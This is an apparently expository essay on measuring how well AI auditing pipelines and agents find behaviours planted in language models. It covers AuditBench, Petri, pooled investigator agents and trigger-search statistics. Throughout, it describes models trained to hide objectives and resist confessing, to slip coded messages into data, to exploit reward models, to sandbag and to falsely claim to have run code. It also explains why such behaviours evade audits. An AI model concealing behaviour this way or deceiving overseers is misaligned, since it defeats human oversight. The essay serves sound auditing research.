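On the Persona prompts, the number of hypotheses that passed fell from 108 to 41 to 0, even though the team used more judgments for the smaller changes, which makes the test more sensitive. The mean AUC of the hypotheses that passed also fell, from 0.74 for the reasoning training to 0.63 for the edited facts. On BOLD, however, more hypotheses passed for the ten edits than for the reasoning training, so the counts don't form a consistent scale of subtlety. The extra judgments may explain some of that difference, but the prompts clearly matter too.

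The pipeline found that the reasoning-trained model stayed on topic, identified itself as an AI and rejected harm more consistently. The edited model drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, turned conversations into something like psychological questionnaires, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. One of the edited facts had Tirana, the capital of Albania, as its answer, so that edit may have caused the political drift. The edits changed the model's average probability of agreeing with the Persona statements by only about 0.015, so a tester who recorded only yes or no answers would have thought them almost harmless.

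The zero for the Harry Potter model is harder to interpret. Pope and colleagues take it as a sign that forgetting Harry Potter had no large effect on the model's values, and that the pipeline doesn't invent differences. The AUCs of all the hypotheses, including those that failed, clustered around 0.5, which is consistent with their reading. But an AUC of 0.5 would also result if GPT-5 had described a real difference wrongly or if the scorer couldn't recognise it. The choice of scorer had a large effect on the results for the edited facts, where replacing Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite or GPT-5 nano cut the average number of hypotheses that passed from 29 to 14 or 17.

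The pipeline can also discard a hypothesis that describes a real difference but attributes it to the wrong model, because its AUC is then below 0.5 and the test keeps only values above 0.5. The team noticed such hypotheses among those from TruthfulQA.

The zero also doesn't show that the model hadn't changed, because on the BOLD prompts it more often left answers blank, made things up or replied in generalities. A tester could call the zero a miss only if they knew that the answers to the Persona statements had changed too, and a true absence only if they knew that the pipeline would have caught such a change.

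How subtle a pattern the pipeline can detect depends partly on the number of judgments. With 400 judgments, a lone hypothesis among 135 needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, and one with a true AUC of 0.55 would pass only about 5% of the time. If all 135 had a true AUC of 0.55, about seven should pass on average, so finding none is decent evidence against a broad change of that size. It is hardly any evidence against a change confined to a few contexts, or one that GPT-5 failed to put into words. Planting a pattern with a known AUC in Llama 2 7B and running the same prompts would show how often the pipeline finds nothing when a pattern is present.

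### When a pattern is both rare and faint

Each AUC so far has covered all of a model's outputs. An overall AUC of 0.55 could come from a faint pattern in every output or an obvious one in a few, and it is possible to tell which.

Suppose a share *r* of the altered model's outputs carries the pattern and the rest are ordinary. Let *A* be the AUC of the outputs that carry it, measured against the original model's outputs. A random output of the altered model carries the pattern with probability *r*, and then outscores a random original output with probability *A*. Otherwise it is an ordinary output, and its chance of winning is 0.5. Adding the two cases gives

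overall AUC = rA + (1 − r) × 0.5 = 0.5 + r(A − 0.5)

With *A* = 0.94 and *r* = 0.05, the overall AUC is only 0.522.

To find how many outputs a rank test needs, let *N* be the total number, half from each model. If the models don't differ, the measured AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3N). A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs the true AUC to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors above 0.5. Squaring and rearranging gives

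N ≈ 6.2 / (3 × (AUC − 0.5)²)

Detecting a pattern with an AUC of 0.94, the average for the planted personas, takes about 11 outputs, though the formula is only rough for such a small sample. Detecting one with an AUC of 0.59, the average for the hypotheses that passed on BOLD for the Harry Potter model, takes about 250. If the pattern with an AUC of 0.94 appears in only 5% of outputs, the test needs about 4,300 outputs.

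| Share of outputs with the pattern | A = 0.94 | A = 0.75 | A = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 33 | 250 |
| 50% | 43 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 270 | 820 | 6,400 |
| 5% | 4,300 | 13,000 | 100,000 |

In this test, how hard a pattern is to detect depends only on the product of *r* and *A* − 0.5, so halving either one quadruples the required sample. A perfectly distinct pattern in 10% of outputs is as hard to detect as a pattern in every output with an AUC of 0.55. These sample sizes are for a single hypothesis chosen in advance. Allowing for 135 hypotheses, by the cautious method that Pope and colleagues use for planning, roughly triples them.

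Applying the formula to the persona experiment gives an overall AUC of 0.61 for a persona with an AUC of 0.94 that appears in only a quarter of the altered model's answers. With 80 judgments per hypothesis, many correct hypotheses would then have failed the test.

### Counting clear cases instead

The rank test is inefficient for rare patterns. When 95% of the altered model's outputs are ordinary, most pairings compare two ordinary outputs and add only noise. A tester can instead set a cut-off so high that ordinary outputs almost never pass it, then count how many outputs from each model do.

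An unmistakable pattern that appears in only 5% of outputs has an overall AUC of 0.525, so the rank test needs about 3,300 outputs to detect it. If the original model never shows the pattern, counting clear cases needs only about 270 outputs, about a twelfth as many. Five cases against none is significant at the 5% level, and about 135 outputs from each model give an 80% chance of seeing at least five.

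Counting the outputs that pass a cut-off still helps when the scores of ordinary outputs and outputs with the pattern overlap. Suppose the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that *A* = 0.94. If 1% of ordinary outputs pass the cut-off, about 45% of those with the pattern will pass it. If the pattern appears in 5% of the altered model's outputs, 3.2% of all its outputs will pass, compared with 1% of the original model's. Detecting that difference takes about 1,050 outputs instead of 4,300.

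The rank test has the advantage when the pattern is faint but present in every output. With the same bell curves and *A* = 0.59, it needs about 250 outputs while the count needs about 2,500, because the pattern shifts all the scores slightly and the cut-off discards most of that evidence. A pipeline with only one of these tests will be poor at finding one kind of pattern. It could use both, as long as it fixes the cut-off in advance and corrects for running two tests.

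Cheap measurements make subtle patterns easier to detect because testers can afford larger samples. *You've Changed* (2025) mixed texts from two older OpenAI models in different proportions and compared the distributions of word counts. It consistently detected differences of three percentage points in the share that came from each model. When it tested several features and corrected for multiple testing, it detected differences of four points. The formula above implies that a rank test would need about 9,200 texts to detect a three-point difference, even with a scorer that separated the two models perfectly. Word counts are easy to collect for that many texts, but paying a language model for 9,200 judgments on every hypothesis would be expensive. However, a change in word counts shows only that something has changed, and someone still has to find out what.

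### The same behaviour at several strengths

The clearest way to measure the effect of subtlety would be to plant one behaviour at several strengths and see at which strength a pipeline stops reporting it. Similar experiments exist for tools that only detect whether a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes the TinyChange benchmark, which contains 290 variants of five models, graded by the number of fine-tuning steps, the share of weights removed, or the amount of random noise added to the weights.

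*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tested a method on the fine-tuning scale and obtained an AUC of 0.87 for models that had received a single step. This figure can't go into the formulas above because it measures how well the method ranks altered models above unaltered ones after collecting many outputs from each. A single output might have an AUC barely above 0.5. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) fine-tuned two models on 500 examples for five passes through the data. Its test detected a change within the first pass, and both this test and two rival tests improved as training continued. Detection therefore rises with the size of the alteration and can begin very early. None of these methods has to describe the change in words, the step where most of the failures in Pope and colleagues' pipeline occurred.

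A simple way to vary the strength of a behaviour is to reword the instruction. *Stable Personas* (2026) prompted models to play a person with ADHD at low, moderate and high intensity. Observers rated the resulting behaviour on a 36-point scale, and the models differed clearly between the three levels. But the same high-intensity prompt produced average ratings of 16.5 for a Llama model and 22.3 for a Gemini model. A tester therefore has to measure both the strength and the rate of a planted pattern, because neither is determined by a word like "high" or a percentage in the prompt.

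*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies how hard a pattern is to name. In it, a language model must work out which features of a text predict a label, such as how a post's author votes. In the easy version, the post states the relevant feature openly, for example that the author endorses the Democratic Party. In the subtle version, the author describes being surprised by criticism of a court ruling and reconsidering their support for gun rights. The best model recovered 93.8% of the true rules in the basic cases, but only 38.8% as the tasks became harder. The harder tasks could have more features, irrelevant details or wrong labels, so the fall can't be attributed to subtle wording alone. The texts were also written for the benchmark, and a chatbot's habits may be easier or harder to name than voters' opinions.

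Talaei and colleagues come closer to a graded test of discovery tools. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer Fanta using training text that never mentioned the drink. They instructed one copy of the model to prefer Fanta, then trained another copy to match the first copy's word probabilities on unrelated material. They stopped training at a point where the second copy often named Fanta when asked about drinks but almost never brought it up elsewhere. Petri, with its new guidelines, identified the preference in 33% of 30 sessions, and Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did so in 17%.

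The team then tried to amplify the preference by training new copies of the original model to imitate the suspect one on 5,000 ordinary prompts. In some copies, training could change all the weights, and others had a moderately sized add-on. In a third kind, training could change only a small block of learned values placed before each prompt. The idea is that a block this small can capture only the most consistent difference between the models, so it leaves out the scattered differences that had been masking the preference on other topics.

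Copies with the moderately sized add-on named Fanta in 70% of answers to questions about the topic, and fully trained copies did so in 74%. For both, Petri's success rate rose only from 10 sessions out of 30 to 14 (47%), which could easily be chance. Copies with the small block preferred Fanta about as strongly when asked, but they also mentioned it in answers to unrelated questions. Petri identified their preference in every session, and the other agent did so in 67%. For a tool that doesn't know the topic, a stronger preference on that topic may matter much less than how often the preference shows up elsewhere.

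## How much is missed when the tool must choose its own prompts?

A pattern with a trigger never appears on prompts that don't activate the trigger, so when a tool writes its own prompts, its recall depends on its search for prompts that do, as well as on its analysis.

Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts activate the trigger, and the behaviour then appears 80% of the time. The planted rate on ordinary prompts is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. A sample of 100 answers has a 55% chance of containing the behaviour, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 370 answers. If an analyst needs at least three cases to notice a pattern, 100 answers have only a 5% chance of containing enough. The table shows how these chances change when the tool sends the same model different prompts.

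| Prompts sent | Share that reach the trigger | Chance of at least three cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary prompts | 1% | 5% |
| 100 prompts on a related topic | 10% | 99% |
| 5 prompts aimed at the trigger | 100% | 94% |
| 1,000 questions about the model's hidden goals | 0% | 0% |

Five well-aimed prompts do as much here as about 760 ordinary ones. The tool only needs to move to a topic where one prompt in ten reaches the trigger, so it doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. Abstractive red-teaming, a method from Anthropic's fellows programme, works at roughly this level. It searches for categories of user queries, rather than individual prompts, that lead a model to violate a stated principle of good character. Across seven models and 12 principles, it found rare violations with far fewer queries than a full deployment would involve. But it needs the principle in advance, so it finds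 unexpected triggers more readily than unexpected kinds of behaviour.

Triggers with several conditions are harder to find step by step. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, which it can do only when the user works at Anthropic and the prompt includes something to comment on. If each condition holds in 10% of prompts, independently of the other, only 1% of prompts meet both. A prompt that meets just one condition produces an ordinary response, which gives the tool no evidence that it is getting closer.

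A tool may also reach the trigger and still miss the pattern. If a model warmly praises a researcher's plan, this looks like ordinary flattery unless the tool also submits the same plan as someone else and sees a cooler answer. AuditBench's instructions call for this kind of comparison. To get credit, its agent must name the behaviour and what activates it, or state that it is always on, and the instructions recommend changing one detail of a prompt at a time.

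### Runs that never reach the trigger

An agent doesn't draw its prompts at random, and its runs can differ greatly. Suppose it sends 50 prompts per run. In 30% of runs, it finds the right topic early and half of its prompts reach the trigger. In the other 70%, none do. On average, 15% of its prompts reach the trigger, and if the behaviour appears in 80% of the answers to those prompts, it appears in 12% of all answers. The formula for independent outputs would then give a 99.8% chance of seeing the behaviour in any one run, but the true figure is 30%.

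A tester who knows the trigger can avoid this mistake by checking each transcript for a prompt that reaches it. Leaving aside lucky guesses, recall then splits into two parts:

recall = P(run reaches the trigger) × P(pattern reported, given that the run reached it)

If an agent's prompts trigger the planted pattern in 30% of runs and the agent reports it in 80% of those, its recall across all runs is 24%. Reporting the pattern every time it appeared would add only six points, while triggering it in every run could raise recall to 80%.

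### AuditBench's agent and its tools

The AuditBench experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues give an idea of how much the choice of prompts matters in practice. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, with a budget of 25,000 tokens and ten guesses. It ran 16 times on each of the 56 target models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. One set contained only ordinary chat, and each of the others added or substituted one tool.

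| Tool | What the agent receives | Who chooses the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The target's replies to messages and standing instructions | The agent |
| Prefilling | The target's continuation of an answer that the agent has begun | The agent |
| User sampling | A message that the target writes in the user's place | The agent sets the scene |
| Text completion | The target's continuation of plain text, outside any chat | The agent |
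| Scaffolded versions of the last three | The same kind of output for 20 or 100 varied inputs at once | A second model, with an optional hint from the agent |
| Petri | Summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations out of about 318 | Petri's auditor, starting from 106 standard scenarios |
| Steering (two versions) | A normal answer beside one produced while the tool alters the target's internal activity | The agent |
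| Sparse autoencoder | Labels of the features active in the target | 50 fixed prompts |
| Activation oracle | Descriptions of the target's internal activity, written by a model trained for the purpose | 50 fixed prompts |
| Logit lens | Words that the target's activity points to partway through its computation | 50 fixed prompts |

With a scaffolded tool, the agent can suggest a direction to explore. Another instance of Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes a batch of varied scenarios, the tool runs the target on all of them, and the agent receives all the results, with each cut off at 128 tokens. The agent no longer has to think up a hundred different prompts or use its own budget to write them.

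The scaffolded tools raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and no tool that reads the target's internal activity did as well. Even with the best tool, the agent failed to give a correct answer in 42% of runs, although it had ten guesses in each. A stronger agent with a larger budget would probably do better at both searching and interpreting.

### Always-on and triggered behaviours

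Sheshadri and colleagues found that, through ordinary conversation, the agent very reliably identified flattery, seeking an emotional bond and self-promotion, which appear in nearly every answer from the models that have them. It did much worse with the model that favours Anthropic researchers, the one with a subtle loyalty to Russia, and the one that inserts coded messages about AI welfare when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. Ordinary prompts often did not bring out these behaviours.

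The model sceptical of AI regulation belongs to the same group because its bias appears only in discussions of specific legislation. The table gives the results for the version trained on documents and given the milder of the two kinds of training against confessing.

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
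| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

In this case, the agent could recognise the behaviour once a tool had pointed it towards the right subject. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle did this with 50 fixed prompts, including questions such as what the target is not allowed to say. None of the prompts asked about legislation. Because both tools read internal activity, they can detect a subject that training has made prominent even when the behaviour itself doesn't appear. The sampling ceiling for outputs therefore doesn't apply to this kind of evidence.

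Neither these two tools nor any others that use the target's internal activity helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. But scaffolded user sampling led to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, again with the milder training against confessing. When the target had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the target treated users from different AI companies, and it found the favouritism.

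The tool worked here because the model had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour during training. The conversation-trained version was trained on many conversations with Anthropic researchers, so it produced messages from such users when asked to write a user's message. If a model has not learned to reproduce a habit's trigger, user sampling would have no particular advantage over other ways of varying the prompts.

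The team chose these two behaviours from many combinations of behaviour, tool and training method to illustrate what tools can do. They are good evidence that a suitable tool can make a search succeed when it would otherwise fail, but the typical gain is closer to the 16 to 22 points in the overall averages.

### The planting method changes the answer

AuditBench uses two kinds of training to discourage models from confessing. In the milder kind, the model learns to imitate conversations after the team has removed any admissions. The stronger kind, KTO, also shows the model examples of admissions and trains it to avoid them.

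Success rates differ greatly between the four versions of each behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. The intended behaviours are the same in both groups, so a recall figure from either group depends on the planting method as well as the tool.

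The benefit of good tools nearly disappears in the harder group. There, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded tools add about 20 points on average across all the groups, but that gain evidently comes from the other three, so a tester comparing tools needs to report the groups separately.

Document training teaches a model text about its own behaviour, which probably explains part of the difference. Before any training against confessing, document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for conversation-trained models. Text completion also suits document-trained models particularly well, because they learned from plain text. A tool can sometimes get these models to write about themselves instead of searching for a trigger. If a conversation-trained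 model never confesses, the agent usually has to make the behaviour happen.

Audits can do much better when the target doesn't try to hide its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's blind test, in which the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models, though five models are too few for a precise success rate.

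### From evidence to a correct conclusion

A tool can uncover good evidence without making the agent using it more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and measured it by testing the tools' outputs without the agent.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the true behaviour and judged whether each output would help an auditor who hadn't been told it. The team then counted the target models for which at least 10% of a tool's outputs were strong evidence of the behaviour. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses at the behaviour.

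These tests correspond roughly to the early stages of recall. If few outputs are strong evidence, the pattern or its traces are not appearing. If the evidence is there but the guesses are wrong, recall is lost when a model has to propose a hypothesis. If Haiku guesses correctly from the outputs but the agent running on the same model fails, the problem is how the agent uses the tool or follows up what it finds. The comparison isn't exact because the tests without the agent used different prompts for some tools. For the sparse autoencoder, they used only the question "What is your goal?", while the agent received features from 50 prompts.

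Part of the gap arises because agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of runs with plain text completion, the agent never used it. On the document-trained behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Neglect probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if the agent also ignored the tool in two thirds of these runs, it succeeded in at most about 45% of the runs where it did use it.

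Agents also chose poor inputs. When they could write the beginning of the target's answer, they often wrote words the target would probably have produced anyway, which did nothing to steer it toward unusual responses. The scaffolded tools choose the inputs instead, and they are the clearest case in AuditBench of a better search leading to more correct conclusions.

Some tools reduced the agent's success by producing misleading evidence. One version of steering pushes the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, this tool lowered the success rate by 11 points compared with ordinary chat. Petri lowered it by 5, partly because its transcripts led the agent towards the wrong hypotheses.

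The remaining losses occurred even when the agent had seen the right evidence. For example, summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy. Checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of the right one among many, so a judge who already knows the answer can overestimate how useful a tool is to someone who doesn't.

### Pooling several runs

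Anthropic's 2025 tests of three auditing agents separate some of these difficulties, because the agents started with different amounts of information.

The evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test to measure it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. Since the agent was told what to look for, these failures show that even a known behaviour can be hard to bring out.

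The red-teaming agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours without being given a description of them. A person has to review the many possibly concerning transcripts it produces, so that result includes some human work. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the misses included hardcoding test answers and deliberately doing poor work on research. Each of these can appear only during a particular kind of task.

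The investigator agent had the hardest task, finding the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had set four human teams the same challenge in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, and three succeeded. The agent had chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the model's training data. A single run succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to settle on an early hypothesis and sometimes lost track of its findings in a long investigation. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in a further round of investigation, the success rate rose to 42%.

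Pooling runs tripled the success rate, but repetition could in principle do more. If runs were independent, the chance that at least one was correct would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. So if the pool contained around ten runs, either the runs tended to fail for the same reasons or the combining step often failed to pick out the correct finding. The team also developed and tested the agent on the same challenge, so both measured success rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

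How much pooling helps depends on why single runs fail. AuditBench's agent with ordinary chat has a 35.5% success rate. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success on every target model, at least one of five runs would succeed 89% of the time. But if the agent always identified the same 35.5% of models and never the rest, pooling would add nothing. AuditBench lies between these extremes, because the agent finds flattery almost every time and rarely finds favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Pooling is most useful for behaviours that a single run finds occasionally. If no run reaches the trigger, more runs of the same kind won't help, and the tester needs agents that search in different ways.

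Pooling runs also increases the number of predictions. Five AuditBench runs can produce up to 50, so the pooled agent would have to narrow them to ten for a fair comparison with a single run.

### Detecting a behaviour without its trigger

Another approach avoids searching for the trigger by testing how easily a model learns to show the behaviour everywhere. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) started with five small models that behave badly only when their standing instructions indicate that nobody reviews their answers. For example, one omits warnings about obvious risks, and another leaves tasks unfinished. Each had a control trained on the same prompts to behave well in every case.

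The team first tried ten standard attacks, five that wrote the beginning of the model's answer and five that asked the model to play another character. They collected 100 answers per attack from every model. The bad behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the altered models and their controls, so an auditor could not have used these answers to tell which models had a hidden behaviour.

Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each pair on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour without the trigger, changing only a small share of the weights. When training could change about 5% of the weights, the model that already had the behaviour learned to show it generally faster than its control did. Neither model learned anything when training could change too few weights, and the two became hard to tell apart when it could change too many. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from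 the original Qwen3-14B model, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behaviours. The team had chosen those seven for how clearly they showed their planted behaviours.

They also tried it on an unplanted behaviour. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. The team's own test prompts didn't trigger this, but an earlier large-scale automated search had found prompts that do. Fine-tuning restricted to 5% of the trainable weights, using examples of the false claims, reached 64% of the score from unrestricted fine-tuning. The figure was zero for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs. The earlier search had found no prompts that trigger either behaviour, which is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the model lacks them.

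This method requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so an auditor can use it to check a suspicion but not to discover a pattern that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't identify the trigger, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. A positive result could still give an auditor reason to keep looking for the trigger when the search has so far failed.

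## Do the analyst's expectations help or hinder?

An agent that writes its own prompts will target what it expects to find, and much of that expectation comes from whoever set up the test. A *briefing* is what the analyst, human or machine, has heard or expects before looking. Changing the briefing can greatly change a pipeline's recall on the same models. The table gives five briefings for a model with a hidden preference for one brand of laptop.

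| Briefing | What the analyst hears | What the analyst still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Describe how this model behaves." | Decide whether anything is odd, then find it and name it |
| Something is planted | "This model has a hidden habit." | Find the habit and name it |
| The right topic | "Look at its shopping advice." | Name the habit |
| A wrong hypothesis | "We think it flatters users." | Give up the hypothesis, then find the real habit |
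| The exact pattern | "Does it favour this brand of laptop?" | Check one claim |

An analyst who knows the exact pattern is verifying it rather than discovering it. In the earlier invented example of a four-stage pipeline, recall was 0.30. If the analyst already has the hypothesis and its wording, only the sampling (0.8) and validation (0.7) stages can still miss the pattern, so recall rises to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 even though the pipeline is no better at discovery.

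Published success rates mix verification and discovery. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the evaluation agent succeeded at verification 88% of the time and the investigator agent succeeded at discovery 13% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence about which agent is better.

### When the analyst knows that something is there

Sheshadri and colleagues tell their AuditBench agent that the target has a planted behaviour. The agent's standing instructions describe the behaviour as "misaligned" and "concerning". A message repeated throughout the run says that "there IS a specific quirk" and urges the agent to keep looking even if it feels certain of its answer. All of the agent's success rates come from runs with these prompts.

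In routine use, an analyst doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and so may stop after an hour of normal answers or decide that a slight oddity isn't worth reporting. An agent that has been told a pattern exists has little reason to do either. It also has ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, so it loses nothing by naming its best candidate.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the evidence about each target model adds up to a single suspicion score. For clean models, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For models with a pattern, the curve has the same width but a mean of 2. If *p* is the share of models that the analyst believes have a pattern, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is to report a pattern whenever the score exceeds

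cut-off = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

| Share of models believed to have a pattern | Cut-off | Recall | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

Recall falls from 84% to 10% even though the evidence and the analyst's skill stay the same. An analyst who is certain that a pattern is present applies no cut-off and reports the best candidate. So AuditBench's success rates probably overstate how often the same agent would report the same behaviours in a routine check.

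An analyst who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm should use a lower cut-off. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off when 1% of models have a pattern is 1.0 again. Recall returns to 84%, but the analyst gets about 19 false alarms for every true find. The auditor that described hidden quirks in most of its readings of quirk-free models had a similar problem, even though it could have answered that there were none.

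AuditBench's scaffolded tools also give the second model, which writes the batches of prompts, a hint that isn't in the agent's main instructions. The second model is told that the behaviour isn't harmful or toxic but relates to general worries about AI safety. This hint could explain some of these tools' advantage over ordinary chat, though the number and variety of the prompts seem more likely to explain most of it.

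### Naming the topic

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test, using planted patterns, of the value of giving a tool a topic. The pipeline compares two collections of texts with a goal stated by the user, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. To test it, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues built SYND5, a set of 300 synthetic problems with known answers.

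In each problem, a language model wrote two collections of texts that differ in two of three respects, which are topic, genre and language. One difference is relevant to the stated goal and the other is a distractor. Suppose the goal is to learn how the collections differ in topic. One collection is mostly about sport and the other mostly about art, but one is entirely in English and the other entirely in French. The correct answer is "is sports-related". The distractor is usually easier to notice because it applies to every text, whereas the relevant difference applies to between 60% and 100% of them. Another language model, Claude v1.3, judged whether the pipeline's answer meant the same as the correct one.

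The pipeline showed samples of both collections to a language model, which proposed hypotheses. An optional validation step then scored how well each hypothesis separated the collections and kept the best one. Without this step, the pipeline picked one of the hypotheses at random. In the versions without a goal, the model was prompted only to describe how the first collection differed from the second.

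| Model that proposed hypotheses | Validation step | Accuracy with the goal | Accuracy without the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | No | 4% | 1% |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | No | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 27% | 15% |

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are now only of historical interest. The goal helped in all four comparisons, but much of the gain may have come from indicating which difference the tester wanted, rather than from making the pipeline better at detecting differences. Both planted differences are real, but only the relevant one counts, so a pipeline that reported the language difference in the example would have scored zero despite being correct.

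Zhong and colleagues found a similar benefit on real problems. Three of them rated 400 hypotheses without knowing which had come from a prompt with a goal. They judged 79% of the hypotheses directly relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it didn't. Including a goal clearly helps a user who knows what to ask. But it could exclude the most useful findings for someone looking for unsuspected behaviours, because surprising findings are often irrelevant to the stated goal.

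A tester could also use the SYND5 collections to measure how much a misleading briefing reduces accuracy. The tester would state a goal about language, count only the topic difference as correct, and compare the result with the accuracy when no goal is given.

### When the hints point elsewhere

AuditBench comes closer to testing misleading hints. In one set of runs, the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations between Petri and the target. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, so the summaries pointed towards some planted behaviours and away from others.

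| Behaviour | Runs | Found with ordinary chat | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to users even when they are wrong | 64 | 17 | 41 |
| Cares strongly about animal welfare | 64 | 60 | 37 |
| All 14 behaviours | 896 | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The gain on deference and the loss on animal welfare almost cancel out. The overall drop is equivalent to about 41 successful runs, so all of the net loss came from the other 12 behaviours. If deference and animal welfare were typical of good and bad hints, a hint would need to be right about half the time to be worth giving.

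Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with ordinary chat almost never raised. None of the 14 planted behaviours is self-preservation. Reading the summaries didn't use up the agent's 25,000-token allowance, which excludes tool output. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on Petri's results instead of exploring for themselves.

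The summaries contain evidence as well as ideas, so this is an imperfect test of expectations. The improvement on deference may have come from seeing the behaviour in long conversations rather than from having the idea. A cleaner test would give each agent one sentence naming a topic, with no transcripts, and make the topic right for some agents and wrong for others.

### Four teams and a concealed objective

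Marks and colleagues tested human analysts who knew that something was wrong with a model but not what. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

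Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Only three of them had a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, all four received one of the 52 odd behaviours as a further hint. They then had to explain its cause and list other bad behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to identify that the model was exploiting flaws in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

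Of the four teams, only the three with training data succeeded. They had found the small part of the data that described the flaws, and could then compile the list by reading those documents or asking the model what it knew about the subject. Since the answers came after the hint, the result doesn't show how many teams would have succeeded on the open-ended investigation alone. Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and note that a small part of a real model's training data may not explain its faults.

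One researcher on the best-performing team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model inputs such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", then used a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious features. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data, using the same sentence, found the documents equally well. The documents discussed unintended behaviour in AI systems, so a general suspicion was enough to find them.

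That shortcut works only if the training data discusses the fault in similar terms. Searching the data for the odd chocolate recipe returned only recipes. The sparse autoencoder did better with the recipe, because features about reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote it. An analyst who begins with an odd answer and no general suspicion may therefore need different tools.

### Narrow questions and hidden gorillas

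In a well-known psychology experiment, people watch a film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, adapted the idea to data analysis. They gave students an invented data set containing the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people, which showed a waving gorilla when one variable was plotted against the other.

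One group of students had three hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women differ in their average number of steps, and could add any other conclusions. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data. The gorilla was found by 5 of the 19 students with hypotheses (26%) and 9 of the 14 without (64%). Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is about 2.4.

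The evidence is also weaker than readers might infer from the published p-value of 0.034. In *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, published on Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculate that the results are about six times more likely if hypotheses hinder discovery than if they make no difference. They call this modest evidence and hope for a larger experiment.

The likely cause is that students could test the three hypotheses without a plot, and those who had them often didn't draw one. In automated analysis, the Petri summaries similarly led agents to ask fewer questions of their own.

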